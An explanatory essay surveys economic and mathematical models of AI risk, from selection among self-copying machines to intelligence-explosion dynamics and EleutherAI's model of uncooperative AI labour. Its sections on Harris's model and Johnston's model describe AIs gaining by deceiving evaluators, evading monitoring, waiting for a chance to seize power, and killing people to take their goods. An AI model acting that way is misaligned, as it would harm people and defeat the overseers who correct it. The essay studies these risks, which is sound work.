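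Cowen had asked for two assumptions: that people keep the AIs that please them, and that people can write incentive contracts for AIs. Both make this story less plausible. In Marginal Revolution, he doubted that many people want ruthless assistants, since few try to hire ruthless employees.

Incentive contracts are meant to solve the principal-agent problem, in which a principal wants work done but can't watch the agent do it. A taxi owner can solve it by renting out the cab for a fixed daily fee and letting the driver keep the fares. The driver then gains or loses the full value of each decision, and so works as hard as the work is worth. This is ideal if the driver doesn't mind risk. A driver who fears a bad day will want a steadier wage, which gives less reason to work hard. Cowen thought AIs might be indifferent to risk, in which case people could get the best possible result from them.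 If the AIs did no work at all, people might stop investing in them, which would be another form of selection.

### The economy of Ely and Szentes

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) model selection among AIs in a market. Unlike the AIs in Hendrycks's argument, which compete with people, their machines only help people produce things, and none of them wants anything.

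Each machine consists of hardware and a program. A firm buys a machine at the market price, decides how much electricity to give it, and sells whatever it makes. The program is a single number, *h*. A machine first makes up to *h* copies of itself, program included, and then turns the rest of its output into consumption goods, which stand for everything people want. Machines last for one round, so the economy has to replace them all each time. If *H* machines share *E* units of electricity and produce a total output of *F*(*H*, *E*), people can consume

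*C* = *F*(*H*, *E*) − *H*.

Ely and Szentes assume constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as many machines with twice as much electricity produce twice as much. They also assume a fixed supply of electricity.

For example, suppose the production rule is *F* = 4*HE*/(*H* + *E*), which is invented for illustration, and there are 100 units of electricity. With 100 machines, the economy produces 200 units of output, of which 100 replace the machines and 100 are consumed. Consumption is highest with 100 machines, and would fall to about 99.5 with either 90 or 110. The best program is therefore *h* = 1, so each machine makes one copy of itself and one consumption good. In equilibrium, a machine, a unit of electricity and a consumption good each cost 1. A firm spends 2 on a machine and its electricity and earns 2 from what the machine makes, so it breaks even, as firms do under perfect competition.

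A copying error could produce a machine with *h* = 1.5, which makes 1.5 copies of itself and only half a consumption good. In Ely and Szentes's model, whether such machines spread or die out depends on what buyers can see.

If buyers can read each program exactly, every kind of machine has its own price. Suppose buyers will pay nothing for a machine with *h* above 1. The owner of the faulty machine can then sell only the half unit of consumption goods, which doesn't cover the electricity, so the owner leaves the machine unplugged and it makes no copies. Ely and Szentes prove that such prices are consistent with equilibrium, and that the efficient outcome is then stable.

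But transparency alone doesn't guarantee those prices. If every kind of machine sells for 1, the faulty one earns its owner 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, the same as a sound one, and its descendants multiply by 1.5 each round. Buyers pay 1 for it because they expect the next buyer to pay 1 for its copies. Ely and Szentes write in their introduction that market forces drive down the prices of such machines, but their theorem shows only that low prices are possible.

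If buyers can't tell the machines apart at all, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity, so the faulty ones multiply. This case has two equilibria. One is the efficient outcome, which any machine with *h* above 1 can upset. In the other, machines make only machines and people consume nothing. With the numbers above, this second equilibrium would have 300 machines. Each would get a third of a unit of electricity, produce one unit of output, and use all of it to replace itself.

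This second equilibrium is stable, because no machine can make more than one copy with so little electricity. A machine that made 0.9 copies and 0.1 consumption goods would help the people in this economy slightly, but the number of its descendants would fall by 10% each round. The outcome resembles Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns all the world's resources into paperclips, although no machine here pursues a goal.

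### Why a small imperfection is enough

The main result is about the realistic case between these two. Before buying a machine, buyers see an imperfect signal of how many copies its maker produced, equal to the true number plus random noise between −*a* and *a*. A sound machine makes one copy, so its signal always falls between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*. Buyers can be certain that something is wrong only if a signal falls outside this range. Ely and Szentes prove that making the signal more accurate does not restore the efficient outcome. However small *a* is, the only stable equilibrium is the one in which people consume nothing.

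This is because very small errors gain more from extra copying than they lose through detection. As an illustration, not Ely and Szentes's formula, suppose that a machine making *d* extra copies gains 0.1*d* in reproduction and loses 10*d*² because the market sometimes detects it.

| Extra copies, *d* | Gain, 0.1*d* | Penalty, 10*d*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

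The market eliminates the machine with *d* = 0.1, since the penalty is ten times the gain. But at *d* = 0.001 the gain is ten times the penalty, so that machine spreads. Better detection shrinks the range of *d* in which machines spread but doesn't eliminate it. If detection became a hundred times better, the penalty would be 1,000*d*², and machines with *d* below 0.0001 would still spread.

In the actual proof, Ely and Szentes suppose that buyers destroy all of a machine's copies whenever its signal falls outside the normal range. This is the harshest treatment possible. A machine that makes *h* copies then leaves, on average, at least

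*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

surviving copies, where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the noise is below *x*. At *h* = 1 this equals 1. As *h* rises above 1, it changes at the rate *G*(1 + *a* − *h*) − *h* × *g*(1 + *a* − *h*), where *g* measures how likely the noise is to be close to a given value. At *h* = 1, *G* is 1 and *g* is 0, because noise close to its maximum is extremely rare. The rate is therefore 1, so a machine with *h* slightly above 1 leaves more than one surviving copy.

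This shows that small errors spread, but not why they should end in ruin. Ely and Szentes compare equilibria without tracing the path between them, but the example suggests what that path might look like. Suppose machines with *h* = 1.01 have displaced the sound ones. A hundred machines become 101, then 102, while the supply of electricity stays the same. If firms keep them all running, each machine gets less electricity and produces less, and because it makes its copies first, the whole loss comes out of what people consume. After about 110 rounds there are nearly 300 machines and almost nothing left for people to consume. Firms might instead throw the surplus machines away, but Ely and Szentes considered free disposal and expected qualitatively the same result.

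### Which assumptions carry the result

Cowen shared the paper in October 2023 in a Marginal Revolution post, *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that, whether or not readers agreed with it, "we finally have a model of some of these claims", and he suggested three changes.

He first proposed dropping constant returns to scale, because machines would find it harder to keep reproducing if additional copies required more output. This would probably slow the takeover without preventing it. Suppose that any copying beyond the first copy takes twice as much output. A machine that diverts 0.01 units of output would then gain 0.005 extra copies instead of 0.01. That is still a gain, and the smaller excess is less likely to show up in the signal. To stop the process, extra copies would have to require so much output that no machine could make any.

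Cowen also wanted richer contracts because, as he read the draft, all people could do about a faulty machine was destroy it if they detected it. But a contract needs an agent that wants something, and these machines want nothing. Making them want payment wouldn't help much if machines that ignored the payment still left more copies. A contract would have to reward good behaviour with more copies, which buyers already do when they choose between machines. The model therefore already includes Cowen's other assumption, that people reproduce the machines that please them. People still lose everything, because they can judge machines only by a signal that misses small faults.

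Finally, he suggested considering faulty machines that reproduce at the expense of other machines. If such a machine erased its neighbour's program and installed its own, but still made one copy and one consumption good, people would lose nothing. Natural selection among AIs is dangerous to people only if the winners grow by using what people need.

Three other assumptions matter at least as much. The first is the shape of the noise. In the proof, noise near the edge of its range is vanishingly rare. Suppose instead that the noise is equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. A machine that makes *d* extra copies then falls outside the normal range with probability 5*d*, five times its gain. If buyers destroy whatever falls outside the range, every such machine dies out and the efficient outcome survives. The claim about "any imperfection" therefore covers only noise that tapers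 off smoothly, as most real measurement error probably does.

The theorem shows where the economy ends up if nothing else changes, but not how long it takes to get there. More precise signals don't make the economy stable, but they can delay disaster for a long time. Suppose the noise lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and is most likely to be near zero and steadily less likely towards the edges. The fastest-growing faulty machines make about 0.01 extra copies, and after detection their numbers grow by about 0.5% per round. Starting from one machine in a million, they need about 2,800 rounds to become as numerous as the sound ones. With a signal ten times as precise, they need about 280,000. If a round takes a day, the first case takes about eight years and the second more than 750.

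Ely and Szentes's most important assumptions are that people can't modify the software and that every machine passes on its own program. Companies today usually copy an AI model from a stored file, so an error in one copy doesn't affect the next. If firms reinstalled the original program on a random 1% of new machines each round, the number of faulty machines in the example with 0.5% growth would change by a factor of 1.005 × 0.99 ≈ 0.995 per round, and they would slowly disappear. Firms wouldn't need to know which machines were faulty. But this works only if they have a sound original, and they may not have one if AIs design their own successors.

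### Breeding AIs like dogs

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich dispute an earlier step in Hendrycks's argument. They accept that AI development may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs differ, they pass on their traits, and some leave more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. Natural selection tends to favour selfishness when nobody directs it, but if people control reproduction, the outcome depends on what they want.

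Hendrycks noticed the difference between natural and artificial selection, but set it aside in an appendix because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting what future AIs will be like. They say AI has been domesticated so far, because people decide which systems to build, release and discard. They accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs, and armies may want lethal AIs.

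They also answer the objection that competition will force companies to be careless. Airlines have competed for decades, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the company. Nuclear power has also become safer, contrary to early predictions.

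These examples are encouraging about dangers that customers and regulators can see, but Ely and Szentes model faults that are too small to notice. The firms in the model control which machines they buy and which they plug in, so the machines are domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition, and people still end up with nothing. Boudry and Friederich aren't very worried about opacity, because breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, though they do mention that breeders sometimes got poisonous potatoes.

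Boudry and Friederich point out that an AI that pretends to be docile so that people keep copying it must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to be the cause, AIs would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers noticing and responding. Boudry and Friederich knew of no compelling reason to expect this. In Ely and Szentes's model, something similar happens without the machines intending to deceive anyone, because each small fault looks like ordinary noise.

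But the buyers in that model are far more passive than dog breeders. They treat every signal in the normal range as proof that a machine is sound, whereas a breeder who wants calm dogs avoids breeding from the most aggressive ones, even if they are normal for the breed. Suppose buyers scrapped the 2% of machines with the highest signals. With the same noise as before, 98% of sound machines would pass, but only 95.5% of those making 0.01 extra copies. The number of faulty machines would fall by about 1.6% relative to sound ones each round, and they would eventually die out, though buyers would also have to replace a few sound machines. No firm in the model has a reason to do this alone, because it believes the machines it would be scrapping are fine. A regulator, or buyers who knew that copying errors happen, might insist on it.

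The domestication argument is therefore stronger than Ely and Szentes's theorem suggests, provided that someone actively selects for the right trait and can measure it. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become a grave danger if they went feral, copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels discussed how AI might evolve in a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), they think we are entering an era of "evolvable AI", which might bring one of the major transitions in the history of life. Boudry called the paper important in Quillette's *Why AI is not about to go feral* (2026), though he doesn't think AIs will go feral soon, as the title indicates.

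### AIs that design their successors

Dogs resemble their parents, and so do Ely and Szentes's machines, but an AI that designs a new AI might produce something very different from itself. Boudry and Friederich thought that such AIs would plan their own development, so selection would not be blind. Kenneth Harris of University College London's Institute of Neurology modeled this case in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026). The model replaces small random mutations with a tree of possible programs. Each program designs descendants further out along the tree, and the process never returns to an earlier point.

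Control is divided in this model. People can't control what a program designs, but they decide how much computing power its descendants receive, which Harris calls its fitness. If *y*ₙ(*t*) is the amount of program *n* in generation *t*, the amount of program *m* in the next generation is

*y*ₘ(*t* + 1) = Σₙ *Q*ₘₙ *f*ₙ *y*ₙ(*t*),

where *f*ₙ is the fitness of *n*, *Q*ₘₙ is the probability that *n* designs *m*, and Σₙ means adding up over all programs.

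Without mutation, the average fitness of a biological population can't fall. If half the population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3, the average is 2. The fitter half produces three-quarters of the next generation, so the average rises to 2.5. When programs design their successors, average fitness can fall. If every program designs a successor slightly less fit than itself, fitness can decline to zero, however carefully people choose among the available programs.

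A program's long-run success depends on what its descendants can do. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 2. After ten generations, one unit of A has produced 3 units and one unit of B has produced 512. Harris calls a program's long-run growth rate per generation its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. Someone who chose between them on present performance would pick A, even though B grows faster in the long run.

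Harris then adds the assumptions that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which makes only exact copies of itself. With these assumptions, good designs can never be lost, and he proves that almost all of the population eventually comes close to the highest fitness any reachable program can have.

This is good news only if people reward the right thing. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of its real usefulness and its success at deceiving the people who evaluate it, and that some reachable programs come close to the maximum of both. Harris proves that the population will then approach both maxima. If usefulness can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3, a program with both has fitness 13 and outgrows an honest one with fitness 10 by a factor of almost 14 in ten generations. Even if deception reduced usefulness,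 a program with 8 and 3 would still beat an honest one with 10. Locked copies preserve whatever people rewarded, including skill at deceiving them, so they can do harm here, whereas clean copies could save Ely and Szentes's economy.

Harris's result doesn't require any AI to start out selfish, so it avoids Boudry and Friederich's charge of circularity. But it assumes that successful deceivers are among the programs that AIs can reach, and that evaluators never learn to recognise them. Harris acknowledges that his AIs don't communicate, form coalitions, borrow from other designs or adjust their strategy to what people do. He also shows that high average fitness may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. If 0.01% of a million running systems are bad, there are a hundred bad systems, and one may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

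Two simulations from 2026 are consistent with his result. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* simulates a population of models that reproduce according to their results on alignment tests. With random changes between generations, giving the tests more weight in reproduction lowered the models' average true value from −0.058 to −0.083. The scale is artificial, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. In *Evolving Deception*, AI agents that repeatedly revised themselves while competing for bids became more deceptive, and the deception persisted. Neither simulation shows how closely real developers will resemble its simulated evaluators.

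Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective measures, such as scores on well-defined computing tasks, instead of human judgement. An AI would then gain nothing by charming its evaluators. He recognises that it could still find ways to score well without doing what the task was meant to test. Many things people want from an AI, such as honest advice, are also hard to score without asking a person.

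### An AI that can take everything

Rubi Hudson, who writes about theoretical AI safety, responded to Cowen's challenge with a much simpler model. Unlike the models above, it contains an AI that decides to attack people. It starts from an exchange economy, in which people own goods and trade them at market prices but produce nothing. Everyone always prefers more of every good. Hudson makes one of the traders a superintelligent AI that can kill everyone else and take their goods before trading begins.

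Hudson proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI. This is because the AI owns everything in the economy if it kills everyone, and ends up with at most the same goods, usually fewer, if it spares people. Ordinary economic models give traders no way to rob or kill each other. Hudson admits that adding the option to kill feels almost like cheating, and he presents the result as a baseline.

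The model shows that trade alone gives an all-powerful and insatiable AI no reason to spare anyone. It assumes the other points that the two sides dispute, namely that the AI can kill everyone at no cost and with no risk of failure, and that it cares only about the goods it consumes. Hudson considers it very reasonable to object that AI won't have this power, and notes that economists often expect AIs to keep one another in check. He replies that AIs which all wanted to kill us would probably find a way to cooperate and divide the spoils, but his model can't show this because it has only one AI.

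Hudson is more hopeful about giving an AI desires that people can satisfy, so that it would gain nothing from violence. But he worries that AIs with limited desires would be less useful, and that people would deploy others instead. Hendrycks makes the same argument, and the models of selection are better suited to testing it than Hudson's own.

One reader proposed adding production, since people might be worth more to the AI alive. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, as long as each specialises in what it does relatively well. Suppose the AI can make 20 units a year with its own resources, or get 25 by trading with people. If it instead seized humanity's resources, it would have its own 20 units plus whatever it could make from those resources without human help. It does better by trading only if that extra amount is less than 5.

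At present, an AI would probably lose more than it gained from an attack, because people run the power stations and repair the computers it depends on. If it could make 30 extra units without people, a successful attack would give it 50. If a failed attack would leave it with nothing, an AI indifferent to risk would attack only if its chance of success were above 50%. Trade and the risk of failure can therefore both protect people, but both protections weaken as AI learns to run the economy alone.

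## Building a model that runs through time

Hudson's model shows under what conditions an AI would gain by attacking people, but it has no dates. Whether AI can run the economy alone in three years or in fifty depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. A chain of probabilities handles this badly because better AI does more research, which in turn produces better AI. Following that loop requires a model that runs through time.

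### Yudkowsky's open problem

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) noted that nobody had modelled this formally. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled an economy that was run by computer copies of human brains and doubled every few months, but his model included no minds smarter than ours. Yudkowsky wanted people to write down how much extra intelligence a given amount of thinking produces, so that each side could say which historical facts would prove it wrong. He was the best known of the people Cowen criticized for the missing models, but he had asked for one ten years before Cowen's complaint. When he announced the report, he said he hoped economists would take up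 the problem.

Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. If each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, the reaction dies down. In Fermi's reactor, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, so the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

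He then described three possible futures for AI. In the first, each improvement is so much harder than the last that self-improvement fizzles out. In the second, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, and people have some chance to react. In the third, an AI rewrites its own software, takes over more computers and quickly surpasses everyone else. Yudkowsky defended the third. He argued, among other things, that intelligence may not become drastically harder to improve as it rises, because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get to *Homo erectus*.

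The reactor also shows that delay matters. Fermi had time to react only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) builds a model of AI research from similar parts: how much AI progress raises research productivity, how quickly further progress gets harder, and how long an improvement takes to feed back into research. If each cycle makes AI 10% better, AI doubles in quality after about seven cycles, which takes seven years if a cycle lasts a year and seven months if it lasts a month.

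### How long each doubling takes

The simplest model of this loop needs only one parameter. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed set of computers, and let *E* be all the research effort that has ever gone into improving it. Suppose that

*S* = *E*^*r*,

where *r* measures the returns to research. If *r* = 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as good. If *r* = 0.5, it makes the software only 1.4 times as good.

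Now suppose AI does all the research, so that effort arrives at a rate proportional to *S*. To double the quality of the software, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. But the software doing the work is also twice as good as it was during the previous doubling, so the effort arrives twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

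2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the rest follow:

| Doubling | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| First ten together | 3.3 years | 10 years | 1,023 years |

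At *r* = 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite, at 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. The twentieth doubling would take 12 hours, and by month 41 the software would be infinitely good. At *r* = 0.5, the software keeps improving forever, but only by the same amount each year.

High returns alone don't cause the acceleration. If a fixed number of people did the research at *r* = 2, each doubling of software quality would take 1.4 times as long as the last. Software has improved steadily in the past because companies kept hiring more researchers and buying more chips. Dividing the past growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of *r*.

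The forum commenter who offered $300 for a model made the same point without equations, by comparing two examples. In the computer game Factorio, players use mining machines to dig up the materials for more mining machines. Doubling the number of miners doubles the rate at which new ones are made, so their number grows exponentially, as at *r* = 1, until they cover all the ore. A compiler that recompiles itself has less left to improve in each round. The commenter also suggested checking whether a model implies that a self-improving AI should have taken over in 1982. The model above would fail this test if someone started it in 1982, because it assumes that AI does all the research, when people did nearly all of it then.

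### What stops the series

Nothing real becomes infinitely good, so something must limit the growth in the first column of the table. One limit is the time it takes to train a new system. If no doubling can take less than three months, the doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3, 3, 3 months and so on. Progress then stops accelerating but is still very fast, at 16-fold a year.

Another limit is computing power. AI researchers have to run experiments to test their ideas, so a million automated researchers sharing one set of chips will spend much of their time waiting. Software can also only get so good on a given set of chips. If the best possible software is 1,000 times as good as the software at the start, the series ends after ten doublings.

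People can also interrupt the series. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition matters less for a loop that needs no new chips, but much more if better software can't make up for a shortage of computing power.

### How strong the loop is

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Forethought estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every six months. It finds that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put *r* above 1. Forethought accepts that training times and scarce chips would slow progress, but expects ways around both, since better algorithms also speed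 up training runs and experiments. It warns that rules based on counting chips would miss such an acceleration.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate the loop in a follow-up from Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Their results depend on *r*, on how much research speeds up as soon as AI takes it over, and on how far software is from its limits.

The first of these can matter as much as *r*. Suppose software has been doubling in quality every six months, automation at first makes progress eight times as fast, and ten doublings are possible. At *r* = 1.2, all ten take just under five months. At *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, but all ten still take only about 18 months, compared with five years at the old pace. Governments would struggle to keep up in either case, so an estimate of *r* just below 1 is not very reassuring.

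The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has also built a model of how AI capabilities might take off. In its scenario, the loop is so strong that the speed-up AI gives to algorithmic research doubles about every seven weeks between March and September 2027.

Full automation is still a hypothetical case. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether today's partly automated loop already sustains itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. Their calculation follows an improvement once around the loop:

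1. Better algorithms make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On their estimates, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points.
2. More capable AI adds to the research effort. This is the hardest step to measure, and they found almost no direct evidence on it.
3. More research effort produces better algorithms. They put *r* at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

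If *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself when doubling efficiency at least doubles research effort. Spread over 4.5 points, that doubling requires each point to add about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15%.

For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in early 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough. The shortfall may be larger, since they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, each point would add about 4%.

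But other inputs could reverse Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion. They also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year across the whole development process. If that is right and research effort still triples each year, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% a point, so a gain of 9% a point would exceed it. They call their calibration very rough. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, because each new generation of AI helps researchers more than the one before.

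A loop below the threshold still speeds up AI progress. At 9% a point, each 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.56%, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Progress would then be more than twice as fast as without the loop, although it would slow down if no new researchers or chips were added.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain why an acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only the second. Cutting the second to $5 million lowers the total from $100 million to $55 million, but even cutting it to zero would lower the total only to $50 million. Progress then stalls until AI learns to improve the first process too, a pattern they call a growth spurt. They also think AI could improve quickly at tasks that are easy to check, such as making code run faster,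 but more slowly at the messier work that most of the economy depends on.

On the other hand, AI companies earn money from better AI and spend it on more chips and data, which improves AI further. The model adds the strengths of these economic loops to that of the research loop. If research contributes 0.56, progress sustains itself once the economic loops contribute more than 0.44. These loops are slower, because chips and data centres take time to build.

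### Two pools of AI workers

These models show how quickly AI might improve, but none of them includes a catastrophe. The same speed could bring cures for diseases or a loss of control. The small model that a forum commenter sent to Cowen in 2023 did include a loss of control through deception. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, develops a similar idea in much more detail. David Johnston was the main author of the model.

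Johnston models the work that goes into building the next generation of AI. He divides the AI labour into two pools. *Cooperative* work helps people oversee and correct future systems. *Uncooperative* work makes this harder, and both kinds tend to produce more of the same in the systems that follow. Four quantities determine which pool grows:

- *Leakage* is uncooperative AI that people and cooperative AIs produce by accident, for example through a badly designed training task. Johnston's central estimate is 6.2% of what they produce.
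- *Self-propagation* is how well uncooperative work reproduces itself, compared with cooperative work. Hendrycks argued that it would do better, but Johnston starts by treating them as equal.
- *Monitoring* finds misbehaviour, and people and cooperative AIs then fix what they have found. He estimates that they now find about half of it and have fixed about 28%.
- *Evasion* hides misbehaviour. Uncooperative AIs do this deliberately, but misbehaviour also becomes harder to spot as systems grow more complex.

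His starting numbers show how one period leads to the next. They are 100 units of AI labour, 5 of them uncooperative, and 500 units of human labour. People and cooperative AIs leak 6.2% of their combined 595 units, or about 37. The uncooperative pool reproduces its 5, which brings the total to 42. Fixes remove 28% of these and leave 30 out of roughly 600, so the uncooperative share stays at 5%.

Now suppose AI labour has grown so much that human labour hardly counts. For every 100 units, the 95 cooperative ones leak about 6, and the uncooperative pool again reproduces its 5. Fixes reduce these 11 units to about 8, so the share rises from 5% towards 8%. A larger uncooperative pool then reproduces more and gets better at evasion, which raises the share further. The share rises here without anyone becoming more careless. It was low at first because people did most of the work, and their output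 diluted whatever the uncooperative pool copied.

In Johnston's central case, AI labour overtakes human labour after about a year. About 1.4 years later, the uncooperative share passes 10%, which he treats as the start of high risk. It eventually settles near 25%, where fixes remove about as much as leakage adds. People do not hand over control at any single moment.

### What would change the outcome

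Johnston varied one input at a time to see what would bring the share below 10%:

| Change to the central case | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | about 25% |
| Three times as much monitoring | just under 10% |
| Fixing known problems six times as fast | just under 10% |
| Fixing them almost instantly | about 8% |
| Half as much leakage | just under 10% |
| Uncooperative work reproduces 30% less well | just under 10% |
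| Uncooperative work reproduces 3–4% better | full takeover |

Faster fixes have limited value because developers can fix only the problems they have found. This result follows from the model's structure, so it deserves more trust than its specific percentages. Johnston also found that improving only the human part of the work makes no difference in the long run, because AI labour eventually far outweighs it.

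EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter introduction, suggests using such a model to compare four broad policies: spending more on safety, slowing down, leaving companies alone, and making them liable for harm. The central case shows what happens if nothing changes, and the table shows what more safety work could achieve. To add liability, which the model leaves out, someone would have to estimate how much extra monitoring the threat of lawsuits would produce.

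The model measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of by the calendar. So if AI research, monitoring and evasion all slow to half speed, the uncooperative share follows the same path but takes twice as long. The strength of the research loop would then affect when a disaster happens but not whether it does.

That conclusion depends on safety work keeping pace with everything else. Johnston estimates that AI labour doubles every five months, while developers take about four months to halve the rate of a known kind of misbehaviour. If AI labour began to double every month and halving misbehaviour still took four months, developers would fix only a fifth as much per doubling, and the model would end in full takeover. A slowdown would help for the same reason, provided that safety work continued at full speed. Humanity survives through such a slowdown in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*.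 Johnston reads leakage of about 90% into that scenario, and estimates that at that level people would need roughly 30 times as much monitoring and fixing just to hold the uncooperative share near 10%.

### Is loss of control too complicated to model?

In reply to this objection, EleutherAI argues that simple models can work well in complicated settings. Exponential curves have forecast many trends in AI. Epidemic curves, climate energy balances and bank stress tests all reduce a complicated system to a few important quantities. People can also use such models to work out what to measure and which of their disagreements matter.

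It is a good reply to the claim that a useful model must include everything. But Johnston's model, unlike an epidemic curve, has no case counts to draw on, and only one of its main quantities, the rate of observed misbehaviour, is based directly on data. He says in a companion post, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, that he doesn't put much weight on the model's predictions, mainly because leakage and self-propagation are so uncertain.

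The biggest problem is the assumption about self-propagation. Johnston acknowledges that almost none of the misbehaviour companies observe today reproduces itself in later systems, but he treats all of it as if it did, because he expects self-propagation to become more common. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spread this way, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5% instead of 25%. His suggestion that companies roughly triple their investment in safety therefore depends heavily on a guess about future AI.

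### An early warning system

Johnston thinks a better version of the model could warn people before they lose control. He imagines three zones. In the green zone, the uncooperative share is low and people can measure it reliably. In the orange zone, both are still true but the margin has shrunk, so governments and companies act to get back to green. In the red zone, either the risk is too high or the measurements have started to fail. The warning system would only have to work until the red zone, where uncooperative AIs might be strong enough to corrupt the measurements.

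He tested a simple alarm by running the model hundreds of times with different inputs. The share stayed below 10% in 35% of all runs, in 60% of those where people observed no more misbehaviour than today when AI labour caught up with human labour, and in 29% of the rest. The alarm is useful because new uncooperative AIs need time to develop ways of hiding, so people usually see a sudden rise in misbehaviour before the AIs can conceal it. But every good run had a bad one that looked almost the same, so a low rate of observed misbehaviour can't prove that things are going well.

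The hardest case is an AI that behaves well while it waits for a rare chance to seize power. Johnston argues that while such systems are few, they can't do much to stop researchers from learning how to detect them, because someone who can sabotage only one research project in 50 will find it hard to prevent a discovery. That may protect the research, but a disaster could still happen in the meantime. Harris's warning that a hundred bad systems in a million might be enough applies here too, because the green zone limits how much work is uncooperative without limiting the damage one action can do.

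Johnston wants companies to keep old models and retest them with newer methods, to find out how much misbehaviour the original tests missed. Suppose the original tests caught a model misbehaving in 2.5% of its tasks, and better tests later find 4%, then 4.8%, then 4.9%. The true rate is probably about 5%, so the original tests caught half of the misbehaviour. Anthropic's published results show the first part of this pattern, since newer tests tend to find more misbehaviour in the same model.

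One reader asked whether the newer tests might also raise more false alarms. If a model really misbehaves in 2% of its tasks and the original tests caught every case, a new test that also flags 2% of innocent tasks will report about 4%. Anyone using Johnston's method would then wrongly conclude that the original tests had missed half of the misbehaviour. Companies would also have to run each new test on tasks they know to be innocent and subtract the false alarms.

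## Finding the numbers

The result of David Johnston's model depends heavily on how much misbehaviour reproduces itself, which nobody has measured. Most models of AI risk also depend on an unmeasured number. This table ranks the sources a modeller can use to estimate such numbers, from most to least reliable.

| Source | What it measures | What the modeller has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded frequencies | How often something has happened | The future will resemble the period on record, and the record is fairly complete |
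| Controlled trials | How much better people do with AI than without it, when chance decides who gets it | Real people, tasks and AI systems resemble those in the trial |
| Capability tests | Which set tasks an AI can do | Success at those tasks carries over to the real world |
| Structured expert judgement | What informed people estimate after studying and discussing the same evidence | Their knowledge extends to the question |
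| Surveys | What a group of people believes | The people who answered are well informed and understood the question in the same way |

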